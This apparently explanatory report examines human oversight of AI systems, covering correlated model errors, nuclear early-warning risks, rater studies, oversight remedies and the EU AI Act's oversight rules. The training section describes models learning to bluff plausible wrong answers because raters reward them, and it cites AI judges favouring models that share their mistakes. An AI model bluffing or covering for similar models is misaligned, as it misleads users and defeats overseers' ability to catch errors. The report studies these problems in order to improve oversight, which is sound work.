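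Kohli avoided this problem by using people's disagreement about each item to measure its difficulty. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges. A finer measure explained at most about a third of the gap on any dataset. This suggests that the models fail together on some items that people find easy, and that a person judging those items independently could still catch the errors.

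The models' shared errors become human errors only if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 568 questions, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

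AI can also reduce the errors that people share. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one of the two experiments, novices who had used AI while diagnosing shared fewer errors when they later worked without it. In the other, AI help during training made individuals more accurate, but it was associated with more shared errors than AI help during diagnosis. People who have learned from the same textbooks and teachers already share mistakes, so even without AI, few organisations have three reviewers as independent as those in the table.

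### A single decision that nobody can undo

An error can be catastrophic without spreading if a single decision is serious enough. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. A satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, RFE/RL reports.

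Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. But he could correct the computer because he had evidence that didn't come from it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now plans to develop AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss. Such a system could give an officer a better assessment than any one sensor. But an officer who saw only the combined assessment might not know that one of the sensors contradicted it.

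For an AI error to cause a nuclear war, it would have to produce a convincing false warning or hide a reason for doubt. The people in charge would have to be misled and act before other evidence corrected them. Time pressure makes such premature action more likely. That pressure depends partly on policy, because a state that doesn't plan to retaliate within minutes can wait for confirmation.

### No experience to learn from

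The people who watch for nuclear attacks can't learn from experience how far to trust a warning. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system detects every attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years it would give about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be true. If engineers cut false alarms to one a century, about 1 in 11 would be true. The calculation depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

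A long record without false alarms also can't establish how reliable the system is. If a system has run for 40 years without one, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one every 13 years, at the usual 95% confidence level. There is also no record of how well it recognises a real attack. Engineers can test it on simulated attacks and past missile launches, but a real attack might look different from both.

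Alarm fatigue is especially dangerous in nuclear early warning, because an officer who dismissed every warning would be right every time until a real attack. Petrov was right to doubt the computer in 1983, but the warning system would be useless if officers always distrusted it.

AI could help officers tell true warnings from false ones. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. These uses address the kind of technical failure that caused several past false alarms. But Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a real launch is a threat.

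### What governments have promised

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have all affirmed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, especially decisions to use them. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording varies from state to state, and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that there are no mechanisms to hold states to account.

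A state could keep these promises and still let AI errors influence the decision. For example, a human would still be in the loop if a president alone decided to launch on the basis of an AI's mistaken assessment. The promises mainly concern who gives the order, but AI is entering the work that comes before it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast amounts of data. The commander did not say in that statement that AI advises on launches, and there is little public information about how close its use comes to that decision.

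### Errors that training rewards

People also make joint decisions about AI models themselves. Developers ask human raters to compare or grade a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. They also ask people to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the model's outputs may draw on knowledge its raters lack. For example, raters may be unable to tell from reading code the model has written whether it will work.

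Random mistakes by raters largely cancel out over many judgements, but systematic ones don't. Suppose a model can respond to a hard question with a plausible wrong answer or admit that it doesn't know. If raters approve 70% of the wrong answers and 40% of the admissions, training on these approvals will make the model bluff more often. Hiring ten times as many raters with the same tendency won't help. A defect that enters a model this way reaches everyone who uses it, making it a shared error.

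Raters might avoid such mistakes if they had time to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, a participant:

1. estimated the probability that each option was correct
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the estimate
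3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received its suggestions for what to look up. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other participants, so neither group did better than it would have by always copying GPT-4.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many participants who found no evidence against the answer took that as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

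Some of this extra confidence could be reasonable, because an answer is more likely to be right if research turns up no evidence against it. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and research turns up contrary evidence for 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A person who finds no contrary evidence should raise her confidence from 75% to about 80%, and one who finds some should lower it to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants misread the evidence, unless they had trusted GPT-4 too little before the research.

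### Why deferring when unsure stops being oversight

An earlier study had been more encouraging. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the conversations from the part of that experiment that tested factual knowledge. Participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

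That strategy can raise the score even if the person cannot detect the model's errors. In the invented example below, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and defers to the model on the other 60.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on the 40 questions she knows | 16 | 0 |
| Model's errors on the other 60 | 24 | 6 |
| Errors she corrects | 16 | 0 |
| Model's score alone | 60 | 94 |
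| Their score together | 76 | 94 |

She adds 16 points with the older model, which makes her seem an effective overseer, but she catches none of the 24 errors outside her own knowledge. The newer model knows everything she does, so she can't catch any of its errors, and her approval adds no information. Overseeing such a model requires a way to judge answers she couldn't have produced herself.

The experiment doesn't show that people lack any such way, because its participants weren't experts in the subjects and it tested only simple forms of help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports a preliminary experiment with 192 people in which showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges corrected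 themselves through debate. Recchia's two experiments show that people miss errors, but neither involved training a model on the participants' judgements. The premise that a model trained on those judgements would behave dangerously elsewhere is the least tested in the argument.

Developers could have other AI models check the work, but those models may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. The paper also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models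 became more capable.

### Whether institutions would contain these errors

Societies have long lived with technologies that fail. Regulators ground aircraft after crashes and withdraw drugs that harm patients, and no nuclear false alarm has led to a launch. One view is that AI errors will also appear first as small failures, which organisations will correct before they grow. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to many organisations using one algorithm fail and that the better objections aren't decisive. They also doubt that using a single algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

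People have a reassuring record with errors they can see and have time to correct. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can study it while other aircraft stay on the ground. But a rater who rewards a convincing mistake doesn't know that anything is wrong. If every hospital uses similar models, a wrong diagnosis may also look normal because other hospitals are making it too.

The nuclear record is too short to prove much. If there had been ten serious false alarms and no launch, the chance of a launch each time could still have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The record is also biased, because few people would have survived to study it if one of those alarms had led to a full nuclear war.

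Better evidence could show which view is right in each case. For shared error, researchers would need to compare decisions at many organisations with later outcomes, to see whether organisations that use similar models increasingly fail on the same cases and how soon someone notices. The optimistic view gains support if organisations find shared errors quickly, while few people are affected, and loses it if the errors spread for months through organisations that all pass their own audits. For influence on forecasters, Spiro estimates that about 500 suitable questions would be enough to detect an effect of the size his data suggest.

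Developers could test their oversight by secretly adding known errors to the outputs raters see, including some outside the raters' expertise. They could then train a small model on the ratings and check whether it repeats the errors the raters missed. If raters kept catching the same share of errors as models improved, or if later tests reliably caught the rest, this would suggest that institutions can contain the problem.

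The best available evidence on how AI affects nuclear warning decisions would come from exercises in which officers receive a realistic false warning without knowing that it is false. Some officers would have an AI's assessment, and others would have only the separate sensor readings. Nobody can wait for real outcomes instead, because a single error could be catastrophic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such reviews could include these exercises, but outsiders would learn from them only if governments published the results.

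## What reduces these failures: tested remedies and oversight rules

A remedy can make the AI right more often (p), help the person correct more of its errors (q0), or help her keep more of its right answers (q1). Many remedies raise q0 and lower q1, or the reverse. If all mistakes are equally costly, a remedy that raises q0 at the expense of q1 improves accuracy only when

(1 − p) × gain in q0 > p × loss in q1

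so the same remedy can help with a poor system and do harm with a good one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is meant to raise q0 by interrupting people so that they think about a case before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

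| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have rejected more of the AI's right answers. If forcing had the same effects with an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by about four points.

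When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user survey would probably drop the ones that worked. On the complete task, which included finding the best substitute, forcing significantly improved performance in cases the AI got wrong, but only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Later studies gave mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its findings. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings immediately were slightly more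 accurate, even though they adopted more of its errors. Answering first took no longer. In the heart-sound study described earlier, answering first didn't protect people from an AI that had stopped working.

A forcing step can also be a question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step were different, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preferences again did not match what worked best.

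Another way to make people think harder is to raise the stakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which accuracy was 20 percentage points lower when AI advice appeared automatically than when there was none. Higher stakes reduced the loss to 13 points but made no difference to people without advice. The advice also lowered the share of answers in which people withheld judgement by about 33 percentage points, and higher stakes barely changed that.

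### Asking a second person when the first disagrees

Answering before seeing the AI's advice preserves a disagreement between person and AI but doesn't show which of them is right. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for getting a second human opinion automatically. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen no AI advice decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but needs the second person only when the first person and the AI disagree.

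If both people are right on 70% of cases and all errors are independent, the final answer is right on 91% of the cases the AI gets right (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) and 49% of those it gets wrong (0.7 × 0.7). One person deciding alone would be right on 70% of each, so the procedure raises q1 and lowers q0. If the AI is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 83%, higher than that of the AI or either person alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is 87%, so the organisation would do better to use the AI's answers alone.

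Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 judgements from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who had received advice and initially disagreed with it switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people with advice kept their own correct answers 80% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases.

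The procedure needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It helped most when the most skilled people did that job. When the second person came from the top third of participants, the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice. The procedure is a poor choice where the AI's rare errors are the main danger, because it catches fewer of them.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

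An AI that has researched a question can show people the evidence it found without giving its conclusion. This is meant to raise q1 without lowering q0, because a person can use a relevant quotation even if the AI misread it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. Separate groups of about 72 online raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

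When raters saw the search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when it was right (84–86%), but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Search results alone didn't help, so the useful part seems to have been the selection of quotations. Showing the AI's arguments for two opposing verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

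The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made raters worse. An organisation that tested a display only once, on new staff, could keep using it after it had become harmful.

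The method also requires evidence that can be shown without the verdict. A fact-checker can show quotations, but an image classifier may have little to show except the image and an outline, and the outline already suggests a conclusion.

### Sending each case to the person or the AI

Routing avoids the problem of accepting or rejecting advice by giving each case to one party. Agarwal and colleagues favoured this after finding that radiologists combined an AI's predictions badly with their own reading. The simplest version uses the AI's confidence:

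1. The AI answers a set of past cases with known answers and gives its confidence in each.
2. People answer the same cases without seeing the AI's answers.
3. The designers calculate the combined accuracy at different confidence thresholds and choose the best threshold.
4. For each new case, the AI's answer stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise a person decides.

Jain and colleagues applied this to 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. With a threshold of 62%, the raters received 280 sentences (15%) and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. They chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure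 accuracy, so these overall figures may be slightly too high.

The weakness of this method is that nobody checks the AI's confident errors. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people judged, so even perfect raters could have corrected only 47% of the errors. Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about using confidence to route safety checks. A partial safeguard is to have people also check a random sample of the confident answers. A 5% sample here would add 82 sentences, about six of them wrong, which is too few to improve accuracy much but enough to reveal a sudden rise in errors.

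Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, also takes the person's ability into account. Designers train the software on cases that both the AI and a person have answered, so that it learns to predict which is more likely to be right. It might keep a case if the AI has a 70% chance of being right and people have a 55% chance, but hand it over if the AI has a 90% chance and people have a 97% chance. In principle, the software can catch some of the AI's confident errors, if they resemble past cases that people got right. In Shi's tests, training on human and AI results gave inconsistent gains. The predictions also go out of date as people improve, as they did between Jain's rounds, or lose practice because the software sends them fewer cases.

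### Training, feedback and testing the pair

Training can raise q0 by making people better at the task, or raise both rates by teaching them where a particular AI fails. General lessons about AI have less support, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still lost accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. Results for feedback are more encouraging. As earlier sections described, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their results, and people made better decisions when told how an AI had performed on similar cases.

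Most workplaces provide little feedback of this kind, because people learn the right answer late or never. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could similarly add known AI errors to ordinary work, provided that someone removes them before they do harm. This would train reviewers and measure q0.

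Testing the pair before deployment shows an organisation which of the three quantities needs attention, and Joint Activity Testing, described earlier, is designed for this. The testing does not directly change any of the quantities. An ordinary trial contains too few AI errors to measure q0 well. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, a test with 200 random cases will include about ten errors. If the user corrects four of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for her q0 runs from about 12% to 74%.

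Testers can get a better estimate by choosing 100 cases that the AI gets wrong and 100 that it gets right. If the user corrects 40 of the errors and keeps 95 of the right answers, her q0 is probably between 30% and 50%. The formula gives an expected accuracy in ordinary use of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 92%. But a user who sees errors in half the cases will soon become suspicious, so her q0 at work may be lower. Spreading the chosen errors over weeks of normal work would give a more realistic figure.

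### Two trials in ordinary care

The Swedish mammography trial of about 106,000 women used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images. In the interim results, using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

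Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Screening therefore caught about 80% of the cancers with AI and 74% without it. Because the drop in cancers between screenings was much smaller than the rise in detections, most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women worse disease later, but others may have had treatment they never needed.

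*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that checked clinicians' own decisions in Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. As they typed their notes, GPT-4o read them and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor problem or red for a critical one. Officers didn't have to prompt it and could ignore its signals.

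One officer, Vyonne Njeri, described a case to NPR (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert gave her a reason to collect new evidence, which she could then judge for herself.

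The trial did not show that patients did better overall. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

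A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes to be better. Some of that improvement may exist only in the notes, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them. For instance, correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' handling of the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 42 alerts came with unsafe or inappropriate advice, so in most of the 716 cases the officer presumably did not fully follow good advice. In this setting, a low q1 seems to have been a bigger problem than a low q0.

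In a typical laboratory task, the AI gives a verdict on every case, and the person mainly accepts or rejects it. The Swedish software mostly determined how many radiologists would read each case, so a woman given a wrong score usually missed only the second reading. In Nairobi, the officer had examined the patient and begun her notes before any alert appeared, so she had the benefit of deciding first without an extra step. She could also go back to the patient, whereas participants judging a hotel review or a photograph of a meal have nothing more to examine.

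Both trials measured patient outcomes under a complete workflow, with the AI's natural errors, but not how often clinicians missed something because the AI had missed it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

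For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The two checks will catch more errors if they use different evidence than if both people look at the same pair of photographs.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. It also says the amendments clarify a grace period for some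 existing systems.

Knowing about automation bias does little to protect people who can't tell which answers are wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do but barely addressing whether they realistically can. A company could provide clear instructions, a stop button and a trained reviewer who still corrects almost nothing. But Article 14 does make providers responsible for designing systems that permit effective oversight, so regulators could ask for test results as evidence that their designs do.

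### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. He argued that requiring it anyway can do harm. The requirement makes a flawed or contested algorithm look acceptable, because officials can say that a human makes the final decision. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for the algorithm's errors to the employee who approved them.

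A human decision-maker who rarely corrects the AI may still be valuable because, as Berger and colleagues note, a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable, unlike an algorithm. A person refused a benefit can ask a named official for reasons, and a court can question that official. But accountability is fair only if the official had the time, information and authority to decide differently. An employee who must approve 500 outputs a day has little control over them, and blaming her does not fix the system.

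Appeals are a better argument for human involvement, because applicants can point out what the software missed and officials can focus on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. If 60% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 10% of the others do, officials will hear 1,250 appeals, of which 300, or 24%, are justified. They can spend eight times as long on each case as they could if they reviewed every refusal. The other 200 wrongly refused applicants get no help, perhaps because they don't know that the decision was wrong or can't manage an appeal. An agency can offer appeals without having an employee approve every decision first.

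Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Requiring proof of better outcomes for the people affected could block useful systems along with bad ones, since even the Nairobi trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to settle whether patients benefited. Showing that overseers catch errors is much easier, because a test with 100 known errors would show whether they correct most of them or almost none.
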